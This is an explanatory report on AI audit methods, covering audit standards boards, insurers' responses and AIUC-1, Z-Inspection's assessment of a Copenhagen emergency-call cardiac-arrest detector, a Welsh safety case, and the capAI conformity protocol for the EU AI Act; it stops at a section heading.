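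Some questions suit a yes-or-no audit, such as whether a self-driving car keeps a log. It is harder to judge whether the car's maker has done enough to protect pedestrians, and there are several ways to turn such a question into a rule.

One approach is to set a numerical limit. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that limits tend to become targets. If a rule allows a certain amount of racial bias and reducing bias costs money, a company has a reason to stop just inside the limit, even if it could do much better.

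Another way is to make a rule about procedure. ForHumanity's *FH Risk Management Framework* builds on ISO 31000 and assigns much of the work to committees, including one for ethics and one for algorithmic risk. It includes guidance on gathering views from a wide range of people, deciding how much risk to tolerate for each system, and disclosing the risk that remains. An auditor can verify that a committee met, consulted people and recorded its decision, but the quality of the decision is still a matter of judgement. A committee that kept good records but decided carelessly could therefore pass the audit.

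Manheim and colleagues prefer that auditors establish facts and leave contested judgements to lawmakers and the public. For example, an auditor can establish whether a company trained its models on copyrighted material and what it did to exclude such material, but can't settle the disagreement over whether companies should use it. Similarly, financial auditors report when a company's debts exceed its assets, but an insolvent company can still pass its audit.

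They also insist that it must be possible to fail an audit. If auditors discover that a model is dangerous and the developer fixes it before release, the report should still mention the danger, not just state that the model is compliant. Otherwise, the developer could use the audit as a round of testing and present a clean result to the public.

Binary rules therefore work best for facts and records. They still depend on judgement, because someone has to decide on the limit or the procedure first.

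### A standards board to write the rules

Much depends on who writes the rules. Falco and colleagues call for a transparent, consensus-based process open to everyone with a stake, but give little detail. In the revised version of *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue for a permanent body to write the rules.

Manheim and colleagues consider the other possible sources of standards unsuitable. They argue that companies that write their own standards lack credibility, and that government rules change too slowly. Standards from many separate groups overlap and contradict each other, and nobody decides when one is obsolete. ChatGPT, for example, received a new underlying model and the ability to work with images in less than a year, so a standard written for its launch would soon have been inadequate. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT combined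 several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit had tested for this.

A standing board could revise its standards as such changes occurred, just as FASB routinely issues guidance on new problems in accounting. Manheim and colleagues propose that the AI board rely mainly on broad principles, such as openness about how a company trained its model, supported by minimum rules. They cite research which found that standards based on principles lead to better audits than detailed rules do.

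The board could set requirements for the AI system, the company's governance and each application. A model that designs dental implants would face stricter checks than one that designs car parts, and both would face stricter checks than one that makes scenery for online games. A single board has an advantage over separate boards for each industry when the same general-purpose model is used in a hospital, a bank and a car. Under Falco and colleagues' proposal, three boards would review that model and might disagree. A single board could set common requirements and add to them for each use.

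Manheim and colleagues leave the most difficult choices to AI companies, auditors, regulators and international agencies, which they want to agree on how to fund and govern the board and whether it should accredit auditors. The companies would thus help design a body that is supposed to be independent of them. Their cooperation may be necessary, but it gives them a chance to weaken the rules from the start. Manheim and colleagues accept that a board would not by itself prevent an industry from capturing its regulators, but they hope that open proceedings would make capture easier to see.

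### Liability and care

Falco and colleagues write that their scheme would protect society "with a liability shield from the independent auditor". They don't explain whom the shield would cover or against which claims. If passing an audit protected a company from lawsuits, the company would have less reason to fix a danger that the rules had missed. Insurers call this moral hazard, and CSIS lists it among the reasons AI is difficult to insure, because a customer may neglect its systems once somebody else will pay for the damage.

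There is also an argument for giving developers some protection from lawsuits, because companies that fear being sued tend to hide mistakes the industry needs to learn from. Falco and colleagues suggest that courts could support a scheme like workers' compensation that pays victims quickly without requiring them to prove fault. Developers could then be more open about what went wrong. The scheme would still need to charge careless companies more, or they would have no pressure to improve.

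Auditors also need a reason to be careful. According to Falco and colleagues, auditors in 2021 risked their reputations but faced no legal liability if they falsified information about a system's safety. Falco and colleagues hope that licensing will develop, with fines or disqualification severe enough to outweigh anything a client might offer for a favourable report. Until those penalties exist, a shield for audited companies would be risky, because neither the company nor the auditor would stand to lose much from a false pass.

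### ForHumanity's criteria in practice

ForHumanity has produced a large amount of material since 2021. According to its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026), its pool of contributors to criteria and courses comprises more than 3,200 people from around the world. ("AAA" here stands for "artificial intelligence, algorithmic and autonomous", not the three principles that Falco and colleagues abbreviate the same way.) ForHumanity also certifies individual auditors, who must pass a series of exams.

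Organisations begin with a general governance scheme, which ForHumanity's *CORE AAA System Governance* describes as a prerequisite for all the others. The scheme has versions for organisations that provide AI systems and for those that use them, and more specialised schemes build on it. For example, ForHumanity's *EU Automated Employment Decision Tool Use Case List 2026* (2026) belongs to a set of criteria for hiring tools that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk.

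Demand for audits against these criteria is harder to judge. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, until December 2027, so companies have one less reason to seek an audit soon. The number of contributors and criteria is evidence of interest among people who want to audit AI, but it is little evidence of how many companies have agreed to an audit, and even less of whether the audits made any system safer.

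### Insurers' response by 2026

Insurers have mostly done the opposite of what Falco and colleagues hoped. Many older business policies cover AI by default because they don't mention it, but the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has now introduced wording that excludes generative AI. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three such exclusions, which together apply to bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written an even broader exclusion.

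More than 60 insurers asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions in 2026, CSIS reports, and by April the regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. AIG obtained permission but said it had no current plans to apply the exclusion. In July, an executive who had helped write the standard wording told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting it. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

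CSIS attributes the retreat largely to a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models their customers use, how they manage those models, or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Independent audits could provide this information, but companies have little reason to pay for an audit that insurers don't request.

A few specialist insurers do set conditions. Underwriters at Beazley ask customers about their AI governance before offering cover. Munich Re agrees on a target for a system's accuracy and pays if performance falls below it. The closest match to the 2021 proposal is AIUC-1, a certificate from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Its founder told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make companies take certain steps to get certified. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, says its certificate enables insurance against mistakes such as giving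 a customer false information.

AIUC-1 requires annual audits and quarterly technical tests, but it falls well short of the independence that Falco and colleagues wanted. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC writes the criteria, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor and decides which of its products to submit. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because they would lose money if a certified product caused damage, but the strength of that incentive depends on the share of the losses that AIUC itself has to bear.

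The history of cyber insurance gives some idea of what to expect, but accounts of it differ. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, credits cyber insurers with raising security standards by asking detailed questions and charging well-protected customers less. CSIS cites a 2025 study by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who concluded that the insurers had largely failed as regulators. They competed on price, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also never acquired good tools for checking what customers claimed in questionnaires.

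CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations that would do this checking for AI. It also proposes that NIST run a database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's reporting system, so that insurers can learn how often incidents happen and how much the damage costs.

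## Z-Inspection: panels of experts assess a cardiac arrest detector

Z-Inspection is a process for assessing AI systems on questions where well-informed people may disagree, whereas yes-or-no audit criteria, such as ForHumanity's, suit questions with a definite answer. A panel that can include clinicians, ethicists, lawyers, engineers and patient representatives works out how people will use the system, lists the problems and advises the system's owner.

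*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) applied Z-Inspection to a system that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. The researchers behind the system had also tested it in a randomised trial, and the Welsh Ambulance Service later planned a safety study of a related version. The three studies offer an unusual chance to compare different methods on much the same technology.

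### The EU expert group's seven requirements

Z-Inspection began in late 2018 as a university project. Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) recall in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* that a team of computer scientists tried to apply the EU's ethics guidelines to a real system. The team could assess the system's technical properties but not the medical or ethical questions, so it recruited people who could.

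The guidelines came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had set up. The group published them in April 2019 and defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. It started from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and "explicability") and turned them into seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people stay in control, and the system respects their fundamental rights.
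2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, and there is a plan for when it fails.
3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and controls its quality and who can see it.
4. Transparency: people can trace and understand the system's decisions and know its limits.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system works for different groups, and those it affects have a say in it.
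6. Societal and environmental well-being: the organisation considers effects on society, democracy, jobs and the environment.
7. Accountability: outsiders can audit the system, and people it harms can seek a remedy.

The guidelines are voluntary, although EU lawmakers later built on them for the AI Act. The expert group also produced a checklist that organisations fill in themselves. Vetter and colleagues found it useful for spotting topics to examine, but nobody verifies the answers and many of the questions did not fit their cases. For example, much of the robustness section concerns cyber attacks, but the devices they assessed were not connected to the internet.

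Z-Inspection therefore keeps the EU's seven requirements but begins with the system and the people around it. A panel could also replace the requirements with other principles, such as UNESCO's or the OECD's, without changing the process.

### Set up, assess, resolve

In the set-up phase, the organisers check for conflicts of interest, choose the panel and agree on the boundaries of the assessment. They establish who requested the assessment, what will happen to the results, and how to treat the owner's trade secrets.

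The assess phase starts with socio-technical scenarios, which describe who will use the system, in what setting, what each person wants from it and how events might unfold. A scenario for an emergency call would include the caller and the dispatcher as well as the software. The panel members use the scenarios to identify problems, which they first describe in their own words and then map to the EU's principles and requirements. Zicari and colleagues call this a move from an open to a closed vocabulary, and it is meant to help a doctor, a lawyer and an engineer agree on what they are talking about. The panel then checks the owner's claims against evidence and may revise its list of problems.

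In the resolve phase, the panel makes recommendations. It may also plan "ethical maintenance", meaning repeated checks after release, because a system can become less trustworthy when someone retrains it or staff start to use it differently. The process can begin at any stage of the lifecycle, so the panel may help shape a system during design or look for problems after its release.

### The emergency line in Copenhagen

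Copenhagen's dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, were failing to recognise about a quarter of the cardiac arrests that happened outside hospital. Each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by roughly 10%. The caller is always a bystander, since the patient is unconscious. Dispatchers also get little practice, because cardiac arrests account for only about 1% of calls, or 10 to 20 a year for each dispatcher.

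The emergency service commissioned a start-up to build a detector and supplied recordings of calls from 2014. The software turns speech into Danish text, and a second model uses the text to estimate whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. If a caller confirms that the patient is unconscious and then mentions blue lips, for example, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher should then ask again about consciousness and breathing, but can dismiss the alert. An earlier version also used background sounds, including the gasping that can accompany a cardiac arrest. Passing buses and scraping chairs set off too many false alarms, so the designers made the model ignore everything but speech.

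On 108,607 recorded calls, the system took a median of 44 seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest, compared with 54 seconds for the dispatchers. The emergency service began using it in autumn 2020.

About 30 people took part in the panel's general meetings. They then split into four groups: one on ethics, one on law and health care, one on health care alone, and one on machine learning. The groups worked separately so that one persuasive person could not sway everybody. They questioned the emergency service's researchers, studied the published evidence and reproduced the trial's findings from an anonymised dataset.

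The panel had no contact with the start-up, because the start-up had a commercial interest in the result. This protected the panel's independence but restricted its access, and its members never saw the code or heard the recordings. The panel was much less separate from the system's owner. Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and Helle Collatz Christensen, who initiated the project at the emergency service, co-wrote the assessment. Zicari and colleagues call it a self-assessment that independent experts carried out jointly with the owner, so it was not strictly a third-party audit.

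### The panel's list of problems

The panel settled on ten problems. The table shows six of them and the requirement to which the panel assigned each one.

| Problem | EU requirement | The panel's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers may accept or reject an alert | Human agency and oversight | Nobody had made clear when they should defer to the system or whether they must justify ignoring it |
| Callers' personal information | Privacy and data governance | It was unclear who could see the data and for how long |
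| Narrow training data | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system might serve people with foreign accents less well |
| False alarms | Technical robustness and safety | Needless ambulance trips could delay help for other patients |
| No explanation of alerts | Transparency | Dispatchers could not tell what had triggered an alert |
| Uncertain benefit | Societal and environmental well-being | The trial had found no significant improvement |

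Experience supported some of these concerns. The emergency service's researchers told the panel that the system missed more cardiac arrests when callers did not speak Danish, had a heavy dialect or were not beside the patient. The dispatchers, some of whom speak English or German, could handle such calls better. The panel also learned that the system had no CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, although it was probably a medical device.

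The panel had discussed at length how hard it would be for an injured patient to prove who was at fault, since the hospital, the dispatcher and the start-up might all share responsibility and the algorithm was secret. Yet under the mapping, none of the ten problems on the final list falls under accountability, so someone who read only the list could conclude that the panel had no worries about it.

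Zicari and colleagues made five preliminary recommendations. The owner should explain the alerts to dispatchers, and either train the system on more varied callers or warn dispatchers when the system is likely to be unreliable. The owner should also involve patients and callers in any redesign, study how dispatchers' questions affect the model's accuracy, and ask the authorities whether the system needs a CE mark. The team left checking the claims for a later paper.

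### Reaching agreement and recording disagreement

The panel members found it hard to end their discussions, and Zicari and colleagues describe two measures that "forced consensus". Each member had to put a concern into a short written form and connect it to the EU guidelines. Members could also choose from an existing catalogue of conflicts between values, such as accuracy versus fairness, which helped those without training in ethics. Representatives of the four groups then merged the results at a workshop. Zicari and colleagues admit that some ethical nuance was lost in the forms.

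The panel sorted the conflicts into three types. A true dilemma would arise with any AI system built for the same task, a dilemma in practice comes from the features of this system, and a false dilemma has a known technical solution. The type influences the advice. Vetter and colleagues usually tell owners to be open about which value they have put first in a true dilemma, and often suggest technical work, such as collecting more data, for a dilemma in practice.

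The panel labelled eight of the nine conflicts in Copenhagen "true dilemmas", including fairness against accuracy. That label is questionable for fairness against accuracy, because the panel recommended training the system on more varied speech, which it expected to make the system both fairer and better with dialects. By the panel's definitions, this conflict seems more like a "dilemma in practice".

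Some disagreements are still visible in the assessment. Most of the calls involved older men, which could be a bias, but older men are also the people most likely to have a cardiac arrest. The panel also weighed whether dispatchers should be free to ignore an alert. This freedom keeps a human in charge, but some patients may die as a result if the system recognises more cardiac arrests than dispatchers do. The assessment is also inconsistent about the dispatchers' part in the design. One passage describes workshops where they helped design the alert, while another says they weren't involved in designing the system. Both could be true if they influenced only the alert, but the assessment doesn't explain.

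### The dispute over explanations

The panel's longest-running question was whether alerts should come with reasons. Several members returned to it in a separate paper, *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), which develops two scenarios, one in which the system remains a "black box" and one in which it provides explanations. The paper sets out the arguments without attributing them to individual members.

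The case for explanations is that they could let a dispatcher judge each alert on its merits. If the screen highlighted the words that triggered an alert, she might realize that a remark she had dismissed was important, or see that the system had relied on something irrelevant. Without an explanation, she can only obey or ignore the alert. Amann and colleagues argue that a system without explanations does not really support her decision, even though its makers call it decision support.

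Many doctors, however, care more about whether a tool works than how it works. Experiments have found that explanations don't necessarily make people more likely to follow a system's predictions, and can make wrong predictions harder to notice, perhaps because there is too much to read. Explanations of a complex model are also usually approximations and may misrepresent what it did, so some researchers would prefer a simpler model that people can understand directly. A dispatcher on an emergency call also has only seconds to take in any explanation.

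A black box can earn trust only through excellent results in trials. But a trial of this system depends on the dispatchers, who may not act on the alerts until they trust them. To build that trust, Amann and colleagues suggest training dispatchers on the existing evidence and the system's weaknesses. They conclude that nobody could reasonably object to explanations that were accurate, well tested and quick to grasp, but that such explanations are hard to produce. They oppose laws that would require explanations or ban certain algorithms in every case. The EU expert group similarly treated explanations as useful but not essential if the owner provides other forms of transparency.

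Neither paper includes a test of explained alerts with dispatchers. One of the panel's suggestions was to explain alerts by referring to tone of voice or breathing sounds. This would not have worked on the version the panel assessed, which analysed only transcribed words, and an engineer from the start-up could have quickly corrected the mistake.

### The randomised trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the alerts helped. From September 2018 to December 2019, the system processed 169,049 calls, about three quarters of the total, and missed the rest because of downtime. Whenever it detected a possible cardiac arrest, a computer program decided at random whether the dispatcher would see the alert. The researchers later used a national register to confirm which patients had had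 a cardiac arrest. They excluded false alarms and some other cases, such as those where someone had begun resuscitation before calling.

This left 654 calls. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes on average to do so in both groups. They started giving the caller resuscitation instructions in 64.8% of calls with a visible alert and 61.9% of those without.

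The trial is good evidence against a large benefit, but its results are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about six or seven percentage points. The researchers had based the trial's size on a ten-point difference, which turned out to be impossible because dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the cases in the trial. The trial included only calls that the system had flagged, which were probably easier for humans too. Across all 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests, the dispatchers recognised 77.5% and the system 85.0%.

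The trial also provided figures relevant to the panel's question about ignoring alerts. More than four in five alerts were false. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional cardiac arrest recognised. Whether the benefit justifies the extra ambulances is a matter of judgement, but a panel can discuss it much more usefully with these figures.

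Blomberg and colleagues could not tell from these results why the alerts had so little effect. The panel suggested several reasons, including distrust, too many false alarms and a badly designed alert. But in its recommendations, the panel wrote that the trial had shown an important lack of trust, although the trial recorded what dispatchers did and did not measure what they thought. The trial also did not measure survival, which the researchers told the panel would take about eight years at a single centre.

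### A safety case for Wales

*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-part study that the Welsh Ambulance Service planned. In one part, a researcher would interview 15 to 20 people, including call operators, paramedics, managers and IT staff. The questions would cover how the system might change their work, what would make them confident in its safety, and how to investigate an incident involving it.

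The other part was a clinical safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The nuclear industry used safety cases first, followed by British railways, armed forces and petrochemical companies. Two National Health Service standards, DCB 0129 and DCB 0160, now call for them in health information technology. People who write a safety case have to show that they have understood the relevant risks and dealt with them, not just that they have met a list of technical standards.

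Sujan and colleagues planned to build theirs in three steps. They would analyse the hazards in the ambulance service as a whole, translate them into specific requirements for the model and its screen display, and then test the system in a simulated call centre. For example, the service must handle calls in Welsh, but there are too few to train a model easily. The developer would therefore have to argue that the system works for these calls and provide evidence. A trial that reported only average accuracy could easily miss a failure among so few callers.

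The study also had access that the Copenhagen panel lacked. Its researchers would inspect the model, examine how the developers had chosen their data, and interview the developers. Two of the developer's employees co-wrote the plan, which made the study somewhat less independent. Simulation also could not show how operators would respond to the alerts on a busy night with real patients.

The plan contains no results, but a 2025 conference paper by Preston, Sujan and Habli lists the project among completed demonstrations. Sujan has since helped extend the method to cover some of the Copenhagen panel's concerns. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes safety cases that address ethical issues such as privacy as well as safety.

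### One product, but more than one version

The trial and the panel's assessment concern the same Danish system. In the trial, Blomberg and colleagues used the unchanged model from their earlier study of recorded calls, and the panel relied on both studies. Zicari and colleagues do not say whether anyone modified the model between the end of the trial and the model's launch in autumn 2020.

The Welsh system is a different version from the same product line. Zicari and colleagues don't name the start-up, but the University of York's project page, *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*, describes adapting a platform, made by the company Corti, that Copenhagen had already piloted. The Welsh version had to process both English and Welsh, and its British English was still being tested in 2022. It was designed to guide operators through their questions,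 which the Copenhagen system did not do. The Danish evidence is therefore a reason to look for the same problems in Wales, but it can't show how well the Welsh version works.

The difference in versions matters less when comparing the methods. Only the trial could measure how alerts affected real calls. The panel raised questions that the trial was not designed to answer, such as whether callers should know that software is listening and whether some form of consent should have been sought from patients. The trial's researchers had obtained consent only from dispatchers, and the regional ethics committee had waived a full review. The safety case could connect a hazard to a specific part of the design and to a test of that part, which would help engineers more than a general warning about accents.

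### The practitioners' own lessons

By 2023, the Z-Inspection group had assessed four medical systems and one for monitoring heathland from satellite images. Vetter and colleagues recommend a panel of 10 to 20 people. The panel should include at least one expert from each important field, preferably several, because a family doctor and a dermatologist may want different things from the same tool. Adding people late can unbalance the discussion, although the panel sometimes discovers only halfway through that it lacks a specialist it needs.

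The largest panel had more than 40 members, who examined a system for assessing the lungs of COVID-19 patients. They reported over 50 problems, often describing the same problem in the terms of different professions. Sorting the problems by EU requirement did not help, because the groups had assigned similar problems to very different requirements. The organisers then used language software to find descriptions with similar meanings, and people agreed on the final list.

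Vetter and colleagues also noticed that some owners tried to control how their system's intended use was described. They now ask owners for precise claims that the panel can check, and organise these with a method called Claims, Arguments and Evidence, which breaks a broad claim into smaller ones. For example, "the system is fair" might become a claim about its error rate for callers with a particular accent.

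They also advise panels to record disagreements that evidence cannot settle. During the design of a tool for recognising skin cancer, two groups of experts disagreed, each with good arguments. The open discussion led the owners to refine the tool's main goal. This is one of the clearest examples of a panel changing a system, and a forced consensus might have hidden the disagreement that led to it.

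### Later uses

*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent panel's assessment of XPRS, a tool in Seoul that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. A genetic risk score adds up the small effects of many gene variants, and XPRS shows which genes raised or lowered the total. The panel joined at an early design stage, when changes were easier to make than they had been in Copenhagen.

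XPRS uses SHAP, one of the explanation techniques the Copenhagen panel had suggested, so the explanation itself had to be assessed. Amann and colleagues had warned that clinicians may mistake a statistical association for a cause, and a patient who sees one gene highlighted on a chart could easily make the same mistake.

The Copenhagen panel did not assess whether the system was legal. In Seoul, Beuthan and colleagues considered Korean laws on data, medical devices and AI, and added a human rights assessment using HUDERIA, a method from the Council of Europe. The panel's independence was again limited, because researchers at Seoul National University's Graduate School of Data Science developed XPRS and five of the paper's 16 authors work there, including Roberto Zicari, who leads the Z-Inspection work.

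Public bodies have also tried Z-Inspection. *Lessons learned in performing a trustworthy AI and fundamental rights assessment* (Boonstra, Bruneault and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot with the Dutch province of Friesland and a government IT group that ran from May 2022 to January 2023. The pilot examined the heathland system using Z-Inspection together with a fundamental rights assessment.

### Cost, repeatability and force

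Panel members volunteer their time and owners do not pay them, which removes one reason to please the owner but leaves the burden of the work on the volunteers. Vetter and colleagues report uneven contributions and a shortage of qualified people. They could not carry out code reviews, security reviews or deliberate attacks on the systems, though they considered all of these potentially desirable. Volunteers could probably assess only a small share of the AI systems that hospitals now buy.

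The choice of panel also shapes the result. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that past panels had no specialists in human behaviour or the design of screens and alerts. In Copenhagen, the main question was why dispatchers did not respond to an alert on a screen. The workshops included the system's initiators and members of the Z-Inspection group, so the panel speculated about the dispatchers' behaviour, although the dispatchers worked in the same city and the panel could have asked them.

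The mapping depends on who does it, so another panel might well produce a different list. Vetter and colleagues regard the variety of views as a strength. That is reasonable if the aim is to discover problems, but the variety is a weakness if an owner wants to compare two products or check whether a system has improved since last year. Giving the same system to two separate panels could measure the variation, but Vetter and colleagues report no such test.

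Owners do not have to act on the advice. Zicari and colleagues expect owners who volunteer for an assessment to be open to change. This is plausible, but relying on volunteers means that the owners who most need an assessment may never ask for one. Vetter and colleagues compare the process to scientific peer review and regard it as an open question how to get owners to follow recommendations. They recommend dedicated tools such as capAI for checking compliance with the law.

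*Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) presents Z-Inspection as preparation for complying with the Act, since a panel can identify risks before the paperwork begins. It also says the process has improved systems and increased trust, but its source is a 2022 paper by Zicari and colleagues. Independent evidence would be more convincing, such as how many recommendations the systems' owners carried out and whether the systems then worked better.

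## capAI: a conformity assessment for the EU AI Act

The owner of an AI system can ignore a Z-Inspection panel's advice, but the EU AI Act is law. Companies that want to sell a high-risk system in the EU will first have to show that it meets the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment, which most of them will carry out themselves.

The European Commission's draft of the Act, proposed in April 2021, set out what companies would have to show but gave them little guidance on how to show it. *capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022), developed by researchers at the University of Oxford, offers a step-by-step procedure. One of the researchers, Luciano Floridi, had been a member of the expert group whose guidelines Z-Inspection uses. Companies with low-risk systems can also use capAI to check that they are following a voluntary code of conduct.

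### Ethics-based auditing

Floridi and colleagues call their approach ethics-based auditing, meaning an audit against ethical principles set in advance. They avoid "ethical auditing" because it could seem to describe the auditors' conduct rather than what they measure.

In capAI, a trustworthy system must first comply with the law and then work reliably before a company can judge whether it meets ethical norms. Floridi and colleagues go beyond the law because some lawful decisions still deserve scrutiny and because legislation may lag behind technology. Their standard therefore combines the draft Act, the EU expert group's guidelines and the company's own values. The company must provide evidence that it follows those values, which is meant to discourage "ethics bluewashing", or unsupported claims that make a system look more ethical than it is.

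The procedure treats AI development as a series of tasks, on the premise that most failures happen when a team skips or only half completes an important one. Floridi and colleagues took four lifecycle stages from international standards for ordinary software: concept (which they also call design), development, operation and retirement. They added a separate evaluation stage because machine-learning models, which draw statistical inferences from data and can pick up society's biases, need thorough testing before release.

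### Forty items in five stages

The core of capAI is the internal review protocol, a checklist of 40 statements. An employee in a particular role has to confirm each statement, usually with evidence. The roles are the top manager responsible for AI, the project manager who leads development, the data scientist who leads the technical work, and the product owner, who is responsible for how the system performs.

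| Stage | Items | Example of an item | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 9 | The team has defined performance criteria | Project manager |
| Development | 11 | The team has checked that the data are representative, relevant, accurate, complete and traceable | Project manager |
| Evaluation | 11 | The team has tested the model on extreme values and protected attributes | Data scientist |
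| Operation | 7 | The company has a process for handling users' complaints | Product owner |
| Retirement | 2 | The company has assessed the risks of taking the system out of service | Product owner |

Suppose a company is developing a tool that ranks job applications for employers, which is a high-risk use. The tool learns from old applications and from the employers' decisions about whom to interview. (The company and all its figures are invented.)

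During design, the top manager writes down the company's values, fairness and openness, and names someone to make sure the tool respects them. The project manager describes the tool's purpose and sets a target. The tool should shortlist at least 90% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters would interview, and the figure for those who have taken a career break should be no more than three percentage points lower. Floridi and colleagues want teams to set such criteria before they write any software, because people under pressure to finish may later persuade themselves that a poor result is good enough. The project manager also estimates the tool's environmental impact, which the Act leaves to voluntary codes.

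During development, the project manager lists the data and checks them for problems. Many employers used to reject applicants with career breaks, so a model trained on their decisions is likely to do the same. Under the protocol, the project manager records this risk and what the team did about it, and must also explain where the model came from and assess whether it is fair, explainable and robust. The data scientist records the model's settings and its performance on the training data.

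Evaluation begins with tests on applications not used in training. The tool shortlists 92% of the suitable applicants overall, but only 74% of those with a career break. The data scientist looks for a pattern in the errors, and capAI suggests FMEA, a ranking of possible failures, as one form of evidence. After the team removes employment dates from the data and retrains the model, the tool shortlists 91% of suitable applicants overall and 89% of those with a career break. The product owner plans the release, starting with a pilot at a single employer to limit the damage from unforeseen faults.

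Once the tool is in operation, the product owner lists ways it could get worse. For example, applicants might start writing their CVs with AI, so that new applications no longer resemble the old ones. She sets the error level that triggers an investigation, decides how often to update the model and arranges a way to resolve problems. The top manager schedules regular reviews of the tool against the company's values.

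Before retirement, the company works out what to do with the stored applications and whether any employer's software still depends on the rankings.

The protocol helped the team in this example because someone had thought of career breaks. The relevant item mentions only protected attributes, such as sex or ethnicity, and a career break is not normally one. A data scientist who took the item literally might compare men with women, find a small difference and stop there. The company also chose the limit of three percentage points, and could have confirmed the same item with a limit of 20.

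### Three outputs for different readers

The completed protocol is confidential, although a court or a business partner might see it in a dispute or a contract negotiation. Two shorter documents are for outsiders. The summary datasheet contains the information that the company must submit to an EU database of high-risk systems, and the external scorecard is an optional overview for customers and other interested people. For the hiring tool, the three documents might contain the following:

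| Output | Contents for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Internal review protocol | The 90% target, the first result for applicants with career breaks (74%), its likely cause, the repair and the second result (89%) |
| Summary datasheet | The company's name and contact details, the tool's trade name and purpose, its status (on the market), the countries where it is on sale, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use |
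| External scorecard | Purpose: ranks job applications. Values: fairness and openness. Data: past applications from employers, how the company obtained consent, and whether the tool uses protected attributes. Governance: the person in charge, an address for complaints, and the dates of the launch and the last and next reviews |

A rejected applicant who read both public documents would learn that the company values fairness, but not how often the tool overlooks people like her, before or after the repair.

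Floridi and colleagues suggest adding a numerical risk score to the scorecard, but their instructions contain no formula and their example has no score. The example, for an invented shopping recommender, lists fairness among the company's values and discloses that the system uses customers' gender and age, but does not explain how this use is compatible with fairness. A scorecard like this could itself be a form of bluewashing, since readers cannot check the values against any results.

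### Self-assessment and the claim of independence

According to Floridi and colleagues, capAI provides an "independent, comparable, quantifiable, and accountable assessment". They say an independent audit has to run separately from the organisation's day-to-day management, though the auditor may be an employee.

The protocol does not meet this condition. The project manager confirms 15 of the 40 items, the product owner 12, the top manager seven and the data scientist six. These people build the system, run it or are accountable for it, and no item is reserved for an auditor. Floridi and colleagues assigned each item to the person best placed to confirm it, which is a good way to get accurate information from honest staff but does not protect against staff who want to hide a problem or have failed to notice one.

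A company could correct this fairly easily by handing the finished protocol and the evidence to an internal audit team, as in SMACTR, or to an outside auditor. Without such a check, the result is a well-documented self-assessment. Floridi and colleagues intend capAI for outside assessors as well.

Comparisons between companies would also be difficult, because each company chooses its own values and performance criteria. The claim of accountability has better support, because every item has a named role beside it and the records could become evidence in court.

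The protocol makes little use of outside judgement. It has no item for consulting the people a system affects, and its complaints process is for "users". The users of a hiring tool are employers, so a company could confirm the complaints item without giving applicants any way to object. The optional scorecard does, however, include a contact for complaints.

### Acknowledged limits

Floridi and colleagues accept that ethical aims can conflict and that no procedure will satisfy all of them. They give the example of car insurance, where women are safer drivers but an insurer that used gender to set its prices would discriminate against men. They therefore require companies to state each trade-off openly. They also accept that numbers alone cannot show whether a system is acceptable, and they expect developers to help find errors and biases that the measurements miss.

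Staff may also ignore the company's values when they are in a hurry. Floridi and colleagues recommend explaining the values to everyone involved and holding people accountable for following them. This reply is weaker, because the managers who would hold staff accountable are often the ones who set the deadlines.

Finally, capAI warns that its summary simplifies a complex law and advises readers to consult the Act itself. This is good advice because capAI describes most AI systems as low-risk in one passage but expects high-risk systems to be the majority in another. A third passage wrongly applies the high-risk rules to low-risk systems.

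### The Leiden software tool

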